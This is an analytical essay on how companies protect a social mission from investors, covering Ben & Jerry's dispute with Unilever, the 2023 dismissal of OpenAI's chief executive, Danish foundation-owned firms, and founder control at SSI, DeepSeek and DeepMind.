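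| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | No outside investors; a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity |
| Hershey | A trust that supports a school | The trust needs Hershey's profits |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that funds research | The foundation needs Novo Nordisk's profits |

The number of cases depends on how sharply the mission must conflict with investors' interests. When the news agency Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave a special share to a company run by trustees, who can outvote everyone else to protect the agency's independence and freedom from bias. Reuters had ordinary investors, who didn't choose the trustees. Fried and Reiter could answer that Reuters sells unbiased news, so its mission seldom costs investors much. But a wider definition would add some quieter cases to a group of three, two of which had a public crisis. Fried also discloses that he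 gave expert evidence in a private arbitration that arose from one of the disputes in the paper.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

By 1999 the share price of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for its progressive politics, had fallen by nearly half from its peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 for $43.60 a share and agreed to unusual terms to win over its board. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and run finance and operations. Ben & Jerry's would keep a board of eleven, with two members from Unilever and nine independent directors who would choose their own successors.

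The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block any use of the brand that a majority reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity." A licence to sell ice cream abroad is both a commercial operation and a use of the brand, so under the agreement each side could claim the right to decide on licences. Van den Hoek (2025) points out in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the agreement offered little guidance on settling such conflicts.

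For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. This looks like a success for the guardians at a modest cost to the owner.

The open conflict began over Israel. Avi Zinger had held the Israeli licence since the late 1980s, and his territory included land that Israel captured in 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because selling in occupied territory conflicted with its values. The Unilever-appointed chief executive added that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told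 NBC News that it had not agreed to this. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so the board could not leave the settlements without leaving Israel.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six of these states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. The State Department and several senators criticised the boycott. Zinger sued, Israel's competition authority opened an investigation, and Unilever's shareholders filed a class action. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, urged the chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott.

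In June 2022 Unilever overrode the board by settling with Zinger, whose licence was about to expire. It gave him the business in Israel and the territories outright, with the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, so he could keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. The board sued, and that December Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights groups. It later added $2 million a year, for at least ten years, for Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides soon disputed these payments too, and in 2024 an arbitrator ruled that Unilever had reasonably refused to fund two groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. The board sued again that November, and also accused Unilever of suppressing its statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied.

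Unilever had already decided to spin off its ice cream brands, and the new Magnum Ice Cream Company began trading in December 2025. Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served, which forced out Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

A federal judge dismissed most of the board's lawsuit in August 2026, according to *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026). Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) quotes the company as saying the appointments follow the merger agreement, but co-founder Ben Cohen says the company added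 the directors improperly. He was still campaigning against Magnum in December, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (Brady, 2026).

### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in the very short period around the boycott announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. She adds that the shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth in six months.

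Most of this loss probably had causes other than the boycott. On 22 July, three days after the boycott, Unilever announced disappointing results and warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its margins. Its shares fell by as much as 6% on that news. The company was worth about $150 billion, so a 6% fall is $9 billion, or nearly all of the loss in Fried and Reiter's figure. Subtracting that 6% from the 8% weekly fall leaves about two percentage points, or $3 billion. Some of that may also be unrelated to the boycott, because stock markets fell around the world on 19 July over fears about a new variant of Covid-19.

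The six-month figure is even weaker evidence. In January 2022, just before the six months ended, investors learned that Unilever had bid £50 billion for a consumer health business owned by the drug company GSK. Unilever's shares fell about 7% in a day. That drop and the one on the day of the results account for well over half of the 20% fall.

A better test would compare Unilever's share price with those of similar companies, such as Nestlé and Danone, in the days between the boycott and the results. Another would check whether the shares jumped when Unilever ended the boycott in June 2022, as they should have if it had destroyed $20 billion. Neither Gioino nor Fried and Reiter mention a jump. Pension funds' sales don't explain a large loss either. Gioino puts their holdings at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of the company, and other investors bought what they sold. Jope announced his retirement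 in September 2022, but by then he had lost the GSK bid and Peltz had joined the board.

Unilever spent years in court, lost some shareholders and angered politicians in two countries. This could plausibly have cost it hundreds of millions or low billions of dollars, but nobody has shown that it lost $10 billion because of its mission guardians.

The claim that the board achieved the opposite of its mission is partly right, because Zinger ended up in a stronger position than he started in. But without an independent board, Unilever would presumably have kept renewing his licence, so the ice cream would have stayed on sale anyway. The board also drew attention to its cause and won a promise of money for Palestinian farmers. Its worst loss came later, when the independent directors lost their seats because of the fight and could no longer defend everything else the company stood for.

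### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Brockman, who chaired the board, resigned in protest.

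The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the legal right to overrule investors. Only they could elect and remove one another, they controlled the company, and they owed its investors no duty to make a profit. OpenAI had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one of them replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

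In public, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fuller reasons came out later. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, and Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Gioino reports that former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them, but the jury decided the case on timing and did not rule on whether he had.

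The directors' motive matters to Fried and Reiter's argument, because guardians can defeat a mission only if they were trying to serve it. Fried and Reiter say the directors acted "apparently" in part out of concern for safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the decision to remove Altman came from a breakdown of trust and not from worries about product safety. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The two explanations overlap, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't judge whether his products are safe.

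The directors gave Microsoft, which owned 49% of the company, only a few minutes' notice. Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital pressed them to bring Altman back. On 19 November the directors refused and appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new research team. By the next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

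On 22 November OpenAI announced Altman's return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. In return for the old board's consent, Altman accepted an investigation and returned without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024.

Several of the people most concerned with safety then left the company. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded SSI. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work with him, joined Anthropic the same month. Mira Murati, the technology chief who had briefly replaced Altman, left in September to start her own company.

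### Why the right to dismiss was not enough

The board could remove Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

Suppose an engineer owned shares that she could sell for $2 million. If nearly everyone stayed, she would do best to stay too and sell them. If nearly everyone left, her shares would be worth almost nothing, so she would do best to leave. Her best choice depended on what she expected her colleagues to do, which she could judge from the letter. Signing carried little risk, because she had not yet resigned and would keep her shares if the board gave in. Microsoft had also offered to match employees' pay, so even the worst outcome was tolerable. Some employees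 later told reporters that few of them had wanted to work at Microsoft, but the board could not have found out whether they were bluffing without risking the company.

Staff alone might not have been enough, because researchers can't train a frontier model without data centres. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said soon afterwards that his company had the people, computing power and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but had reportedly paid only part of it, so the board also risked losing the money to rebuild.

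Together, these gave Microsoft the means to recreate OpenAI without the nonprofit. If the board had held firm, it would have kept legal control of a company with few staff, while Altman continued the same work inside a conventional corporation. Under the formula for when restraint is worthwhile, OpenAI would have lost most of its chance of building the decisive system to a lab with no guardian. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have given in for that reason.

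The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They had no permanent successor ready, had not prepared their largest investor and gave employees almost no explanation. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. A board that had published its evidence on the first day might have kept more of their support. Because the board that lost was poorly prepared, the episode doesn't show how a well-prepared one would have done.

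OpenAI fits the idea of double trouble less well than Fried and Reiter suggest. They write that the guardians "endangered or harmed" investors, but OpenAI's investors were only endangered. The share sale went ahead, and by June 2026 the company's value had risen about tenfold. OpenAI probably became less cautious when its safety researchers left, but its mission concerns humanity, and those researchers kept working elsewhere. Leike's move to Anthropic may have made that lab safer, which would raise h, the chance of a good outcome if a rival wins.

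Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused either crisis. They may be right about the boycott, but ordinary boards do dismiss chief executives they no longer trust, and investors themselves forced out Uber's founder in 2017. OpenAI's directors differed in their willingness to risk the whole company, but they backed down within five days.

### Companies that foundations own

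Self-appointed boards oversee many companies in northern Europe without frequent corporate disasters, which suggests that such boards are not inherently reckless. In Denmark, foundations control many of the largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The boards of these foundations usually choose their own members, even though public shareholders own much of the companies' stock.

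Fried and Reiter think these companies avoid trouble because their foundations need the money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to give its companies a stable base and to fund research, hospitals and humanitarian work, and it can't pay for any of that unless Novo Nordisk prospers. Hershey's controlling trust similarly supports a school for disadvantaged children, and the trustees have a duty to maintain the trust's income. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, may have to stop a profitable product to fulfil its mission.

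Interests can diverge even at companies that Fried and Reiter treat as largely free of conflict, such as Hershey. In 2002 the Hershey trust tried to sell the company at a high price, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale because local people feared for their jobs. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that the cancelled sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, a firmer figure than any for Ben & Jerry's.

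Novo Nordisk also shows that a foundation's legal power can work when staff and suppliers don't resist. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other independent directors said they would leave because they could not agree with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as company chair. There was no mass walkout, and no rival could hire the workforce and take the factories. The foundation was also pushing for better commercial performance, so it wasn't asking anyone to give up money for the mission.

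In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), the economist Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School studied the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. He found that those owned by foundations were at least as profitable as those owned by families or many small shareholders. This surprised economists, who expected managers to grow lazy without an owner who gained personally from good results.

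*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

These results don't prove that foundation ownership causes success, because founders choose which companies to give away and are more likely to leave a foundation a strong company than a failing one. Survival rates are especially easy to misread. Suppose half of all new companies fail within ten years, and a fifth of the survivors fail in each later decade. A new company then has a 26% chance of reaching age 40. If founders wait until a company is 20 before giving it to a foundation, the companies they give away have a 64% chance of reaching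 40, even if the foundations do nothing. Statistical controls can remove some of this bias, but not the effect of qualities that only the founder could see. Danish law and public supervision may also keep foundations competent in ways that other countries would struggle to copy.

The directors of Danish foundations that own companies choose their successors and can't keep the profits, just like the guardians at OpenAI, yet over decades most have managed well. The main difference is that the Danish directors can tell from the accounts whether a company is doing its job. This supports Fried and Reiter's explanation that an open-ended mission makes guardians hard to discipline, and suggests that self-appointment alone isn't the problem.

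Another of Thomsen's findings is relevant to OpenAI's overlapping boards. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) followed 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. The companies did better when there was more distance between the foundation and the company's managers, for example when fewer people sat on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen think distance makes a foundation's board behave more like an outside owner, who judges the company by its results.

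### Votes and promises

van den Hoek asked which of Ben & Jerry's protections had lasted. In a note for a New York University law journal in spring 2025, she ranked several ways to protect a company's mission. She put private companies that restrict the sale of their shares at the top. Next came formal control, such as the independent directors' right to choose their successors, which had survived more than twenty years and two lawsuits. Promises in the merger agreement did worst. Unilever had promised to consult the board about chief executives and to respect its authority over the mission, but once the two sides fell out, these promises depended on Unilever's goodwill.

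She also expected the independent directors' control to outlast the spin-off, but Magnum removed or drove out all of them within about two months of becoming independent. That weakens her ranking but also suggests how to make it more exact. The directors' right to choose their successors depended partly on a contract requiring the owner to elect whomever they named, and the owner was able to change the bylaws on who could serve. According to Claims Journal, the judge held that the merger agreement did not let the directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He did let them challenge the new eligibility rules, so a court may still decide that Magnum went too far.

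Control rights therefore seem to last only if the guardians can enforce them and the owner can't change the conditions for holding them. Ben & Jerry's guardians had seats on a board, while Unilever held all the shares. The special shares held by OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust offer better protection because the companies' charters create them and each guardian holds its own share.

### Whether investors should be able to remove guardians

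Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians should be removable. When they wrote, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could end its trust, a power they call a "kill switch." They expect guardians who know about the switch to avoid anything that would make investors use it. Fried told Gioino that such guardians can push a company in their direction "but they can't go too far."

A company appoints guardians because it doesn't trust investors to protect the public. The obvious objection to the switch is that it lets investors dismiss the guardians in exactly the kind of dispute they were appointed to handle. Fried and Reiter admit that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, but argue that investors would rarely use it when humanity was really in danger, because they would share the danger and fear public anger and government intervention.

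This answer works best for dangers that everyone can see. A lab's guardians are more likely to face a model that has a small, disputed chance of causing a catastrophe. Investors would bear most of the cost of delaying it, while the risk would fall on everyone. The investors could sincerely conclude that the guardians were overreacting.

Suppose investors can undo the decisions of a lab's guardians. Over several decades the guardians intervene ten times, and they are right six times and wrong four times. Investors undo all four mistakes and two of the six good decisions. If each mistake would have cost $5 billion, the investors' power saves $20 billion. It is worth having only if undoing the two good decisions does less than $20 billion of harm, an average of $10 billion each. The harm would almost certainly be less than that at an ice cream company, but it might not be at a lab whose worst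 failure could kill millions of people.

People other than investors could hold the power to check a mission's guardians. State attorneys general can already take the OpenAI Foundation's directors to court if they neglect the mission, and at Anthropic the power to end the trust has passed to the founders and employees. A court would be harder for investors to influence, but it would be slow. Fried doubts that OpenAI's present terms are safe from pressure. He told Gioino that if the terms made it hard to list the company at a good price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change them.

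Guardians of either kind also face the usual objection to restraint by a single lab, that rivals will do the profitable work it gives up. Fried and Reiter make this objection and predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Sutskever and Murati, who lived through OpenAI's crisis, seem to agree, since according to Gioino neither set up guardians at their later companies.

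## Relying on founders' intentions

Ilya Sutskever helped dismiss the chief executive of OpenAI, a lab with mission guardians, and then co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has none that are publicly known. A lab without mission guardians depends on what its founders want. If they hold enough votes, nobody can force them to keep or abandon the mission. Otherwise, the mission lasts only as long as the people with the votes tolerate it. The founders of SSI, DeepSeek and DeepMind all asked others to trust them, but they had very different amounts of legal power.

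### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. The company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence," and a business model that would shield its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever ruled out making other products first, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. But the founders had not said how investors would earn a return, or whether SSI would cap it, as Hetzner (2024) pointed out in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*.

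Investors were still willing to fund SSI. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists a first round of $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and a second of $2 billion in April 2025, at $32 billion. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, reported during the second round that the company had no revenue. Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months because of its founders' reputations and research that hardly anyone outside the company had seen.

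NVIDIA invested in SSI in July 2026 but didn't disclose the sum. Reuters and Bloomberg put it at about $5 billion, according to it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*. That would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion, slightly more than the $7 billion Globes reported. SSI also gets NVIDIA's newest chips and expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year. NVIDIA (2026) says it made the deal after "obtaining rare access" to SSI's research.

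In late August Gavin Baker, whose fund has a stake in SSI, said the company would launch its first language model within days. Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. SSI had still released no model, product or paper by 14 November, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). SSI has so far kept its promise not to sell a product, but the promise is easy to keep while it has none to sell.

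Sutskever has become less certain about the plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time, and because it is useful for the world to see powerful AI, since people find it so hard to imagine. Asked how SSI would make money, he said the answer would reveal itself.

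Sutskever had a better answer on how a lab without customers can keep up. He argued that rivals spend much of their computing power on serving users and much of their staff's time on product features, so SSI's disadvantage in research is smaller than its disadvantage in funding. Patel countered that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had then raised. Eight months later Sutskever took NVIDIA's money because SSI had research "worthy of scaling up," which left a lab that had avoided depending on customers heavily dependent on a supplier.

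### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng's power is easier to see because he owns most of his lab, DeepSeek. He held 84.29% of it before any outsider invested, according to GMT Eight's *DeepSeek’s $10 Billion Valuation Financing Rumor And Four Layers Of Logical Judgment* (2026). His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the research for three years.

The Information reports that DeepSeek decided to raise money because Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it. *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives another reason, the loss of staff. Ten of the nearly 300 people credited on DeepSeek's April report on its V4 model had already left, and rivals including Tencent and ByteDance had hired some of its leading researchers. DeepSeek's employees had share options, but without outside investors these had no market price, so they were hard to compare with a cash offer from a big company.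 The first funding round set a price, which gave a new pool of options, equal to 5% of the company, a paper value of about 17.5 billion yuan ($2.6 billion).

According to Fortune (2026), High-Flyer could have financed years of research by itself. That may have been true of DeepSeek's old budget, but the lab spent about 11 billion yuan on chips, servers and other infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, up from 1.2 billion in the whole of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek上市进度加快，朱一明参与投资* (2026). In June the US government also judged DeepSeek's latest model to be about eight months behind the best American ones, according to Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round*.

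DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, raised money without giving up control. He was the largest investor in the company's first round, which closed in June, contributing about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan. Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that he did this to keep steering the company. According to The Decoder, nearly all the outside investors had to invest through a partnership he runs, which gives them no votes and bars them from selling for five years.

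He then showed that he had little need to please investors. In July he suspended a second funding round, partly because he was frustrated that remarks he had supposedly made to investors had leaked (Fan and Li, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, 2026). Investors waited, and the round closed in October with $15 billion (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*, 2026), about ten times the minimum he had first sought. 虎嗅网 puts his combined holding after both rounds at more than 75%, while company registration records show about 67%, perhaps because they leave out some indirect stakes.

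Liang also promised investors that he would keep releasing open models. The accounts give some evidence that he is keeping his other promise, to put research ahead of short-term profit. DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan, and it spent roughly 23 times that on infrastructure. A company wouldn't spend that much if it wanted quick profits, but it might do so to make large profits later.

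DeepSeek is also selling harder than it used to. Its revenue from January to July 2026 was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, with a gross margin of nearly 83% on the access it sells to developers. In August it raised some peak-time prices for its V4-Flash model by as much as 400%. In September Liang told investors that revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in DoNews's *DeepSeek 完成千亿元人民币新一轮融资，消息称联想系投资者入局* (2026). If both revenue figures are right, DeepSeek was by then earning about eight times its monthly average for January to July. It hopes to list in Shanghai in 2027, and would then have to answer public shareholders' questions, though not necessarily follow their wishes.

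DeepSeek's ties to the state are closer than its share register suggests. A national AI fund was the only outsider in the first round to invest directly, with voting rights and no ban on selling its shares. It paid about 1 billion yuan for roughly 0.25% of the company, too little to ever outvote Liang. But regulators must approve the listing, and DeepSeek needs scarce Chinese chips for a huge data centre it plans in Inner Mongolia. Huawei can at first supply only about a tenth of the 160,000 processors DeepSeek wants. Because DeepSeek needs permits, power and chips, the government can influence it without using its votes.

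Liang's mission is also narrower than most. He told investors that DeepSeek wants to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and has no interest in anything else. Founder control protects that aim from investors who would prefer dividends, but it doesn't help people who want the lab to be slower or safer.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders had strong intentions but no voting power to enforce them. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold their London lab to Google in 2014, on the understanding that Google would not put the lab's technology to military use and would set up an ethics board. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a secret agreement gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never disclosed the board's members.

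DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get stronger safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. One option was a company limited by guarantee, a British form that has no shareholders. Google's parent, Alphabet, would have kept paying for the research and received an exclusive licence to the results, provided it did not use them for purposes such as weapons or surveillance.

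Google ended the talks in April 2021. It had little reason to agree, since it already owned DeepMind and had covered losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left behind the computers, the research and many of their colleagues. Oversight went to a review body made up mostly of Google executives. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group.

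Only informal safeguards remained: the founders' influence with Google's leaders, and principles that Google had written for itself in 2018 and could rewrite. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. He may have been persuaded or may have accepted a change he couldn't prevent. Google would have needed someone else's consent to make that change under the structure he had once asked for.

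### The case for founder control

DeepMind's experience is an argument for founders keeping voting control. Hart and Zingales's amoral drift depends on small shareholders, none of whom can block a sale by refusing to sell. A founder with a majority of the votes knows he can block one, so he can act on his moral objections. When buyers approached SSI in 2025, reportedly including Meta, Sutskever told staff and investors that the company was "focused on seeing our work through," according to Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025). Nobody outside the company knows whether he had the votes to block a sale. Anthropic's founders wanted to be sure of their control, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes their special share as a way to insulate them from shareholder pressure.

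Founders can also act quickly. A founder who runs the company can stop a release in an afternoon, while Anthropic's trustees can stop one only through the directors. The founder probably also understands the model better than any trustee. In an emergency with a new and poorly understood system, speed and technical knowledge might matter more than independence.

A founder can also take a loss more easily than a hired chief executive, who has to explain giving up a billion dollars to the board and may lose his job. Liang can spend 23 times his revenue because the money is largely his own, or belongs to people who have agreed not to vote. A founder's authority helps with staff too. OpenAI's board failed in 2023 because employees followed Altman, but if the leader employees follow is calling for restraint, their loyalty supports it.

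### Conviction and corporate form

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract was published by LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that the Pentagon dispute of February 2026 shows how much more leaders matter than structures. OpenAI had the most elaborate mission controls in the industry but did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic, which had a thinner structure and a leader willing to risk the company, did resist. Goldblatt concludes that the difference was "leadership conviction, not corporate form."

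He argues that OpenAI's form did so little because legislators designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that add a public purpose to a profit motive. It therefore protects directors who depart from the pursuit of profit. OpenAI began with a mission and added the profit motive, so the same protection now covers directors who depart from the mission. OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when they decide safety and security issues, but they could easily regard a defence contract as ordinary business.

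The timing at Anthropic also supports him. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's appointees didn't become a majority of the board until April, about two months after the refusal, and nothing public suggests that the trustees pressed Amodei to refuse.

But the two companies differed in more than their leaders' convictions. Anthropic already had the contract and had publicly stated its limits, so giving way would have been a visible retreat under threat. It had also hired many people who cared about this kind of limit, and some of them might have left if it had given way. OpenAI was negotiating new work and had just seen the government punish a competitor. It said that its agreement ruled out the same two uses. If that is true, the companies may have wanted the same limits and disagreed about whether to accept the government's assurances.

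The founders' convictions and the company's structure are not really separate at Anthropic. The people who designed the trust had left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its direction. Their convictions produced the structure, which then helped attract staff and investors who were willing to accept those convictions. We can't tell how much the convictions and the structure each contributed from only two companies and one dispute.

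Conviction also looks less dependable because, in the same week that Anthropic's leaders defied the Pentagon, they dropped their unconditional promise to pause. They had reasons for both decisions, but someone relying only on their character could not have predicted which commitment they would keep. Goldblatt himself argues that structure can expose a failure and attach consequences to it, even though it can't prevent one, and that regulation has to do the rest.

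### How founders' promises fail

Founders change their minds, sometimes for good reasons. Sutskever told Patel that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and that this might affect SSI's plans. He could well be right, since early users find faults that a laboratory misses. But people who joined or backed SSI because of its original promise get no say in the change. Sutskever has also changed course much faster. In November 2023 he voted to remove Altman, and within three days he was demanding Altman's return.

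Succession is a slower problem, because whoever inherits or buys a founder's shares may not hold the same convictions. Gross, SSI's first chief executive, left within about a year to join Meta's superintelligence lab, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). SSI could replace him with Sutskever, but Sutskever has no obvious successor. The founders of WhatsApp promised users that the messaging service would never show them advertisements, and repeated this when they sold the company to Facebook in 2014. Both had left by 2018 after disagreements over how to make money from it, and advertisements arrived in 2025.

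A rising share price gives even a sincere founder something to lose. Bloomberg estimates that Liang's fortune more than doubled after DeepSeek's first funding round, from $16.7 billion to $36 billion. He had owned nearly all of the company before the round, but it had no market price. Now he and every employee with options can see what a delay costs them. DeepSeek took investment largely to give those options a price, which solved its staffing problem by tying employees more closely to the company's value.

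Founders also decide what their mission means. SSI says it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and only SSI judges whether safety is ahead. Its central promise has also become more flexible. In his conversation with Patel, Sutskever described superintelligence as a mind that can learn any job, comparing it to a brilliant 15-year-old who still has to be trained as a programmer or a doctor. He expects even a "straight shot" to involve gradual release. By that definition, SSI could sell a model that is far from finished and reasonably claim to have kept its promise.

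Outsiders can't check most of this. They can't observe a founder's intentions, and at SSI they can't observe his conduct either, because the lab publishes nothing. NVIDIA was allowed to look, but it sells the chips that SSI needs to expand and had no reason to test whether the research was safe. Even what founders have said can be hard to confirm. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript of Liang's remarks that drew so much attention in July.

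When a founder breaks a promise, there is usually no contract to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that worked on controlling superintelligence. Hetzner recounts that Leike resigned the following May and accused the company of not delivering it. The team had no contract for the computing power, so Leike could do little more than resign publicly. At SSI, the investors are the most likely to have contracts, and they would probably welcome a product rather than object to one.

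### Pledges to give away wealth

Anthropic's seven co-founders have tried to reduce one of these risks by each promising to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, a co-founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so one who keeps a fifth still has $4 billion. But if caution lowers the share price by 10%, that founder personally loses $400 million instead of $2 billion.

How much this helps depends on how the founder feels about the money for charity. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder cuts a corner only if doing so saves more than b/d, the cost to her conscience divided by what a dollar of surplus is worth to her. Suppose she has pledged 80%, and a dollar given away is worth v dollars of her own money to her. Then

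d = 0.2 + 0.8v

Redwing's founder values a clear conscience at $6 million and could save $10 million by skipping safety tests. If she doesn't care about the charity's money, v is 0 and d is 0.2, so she would skip the tests only to save more than $30 million, and she runs them. If v is 0.75, d is 0.8 and the threshold falls to $7.5 million, so she skips them. The pledge therefore works best on a founder who doesn't care about the charity's money, but such a founder is the least likely to make the pledge. A founder who plans to spend the money on AI safety may come to see a high share price as part of the mission, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors may.

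Founders' pledges to give away shares also don't reduce their control. As Anthropic's founders give shares away, they will keep the same power but have a smaller financial stake in the results. That makes it easier for them to accept losses for the mission, but it also means they lose less money when they make mistakes.

Most founders' promises to give away their wealth are hard to enforce, particularly when they name no recipient who could sue. The Giving Pledge, the best-known example, describes itself as a moral commitment, not a legal contract. Musk signed it in 2012 and Altman in 2024. Transferring shares now to a charity the founder doesn't control would be much better evidence of his intentions than promising to do so later.

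### What formal constraints add

Legal structures address each of the weaknesses of a founder's word, though none of the existing ones does so completely.

| Risk | What a formal constraint can add | Where it has fallen short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders change their minds | Someone else must consent | OpenAI's nonprofit board first agreed to give up control |
| Founders leave | A guardian that outlasts them | Guardians choose their own successors, who may be worse |
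| Wealth follows the share price | Overseers with no stake | The OpenAI Foundation's endowment is mostly OpenAI shares |
| Founders interpret the mission | An independent reading of it | OpenAI's overseers are mostly its own directors |
| Outsiders can't verify intent | Rights to information and published terms | Anthropic kept its trust agreement secret for three years |
| No remedy for a broken promise | A court or an attorney general | Few people have the right to sue |

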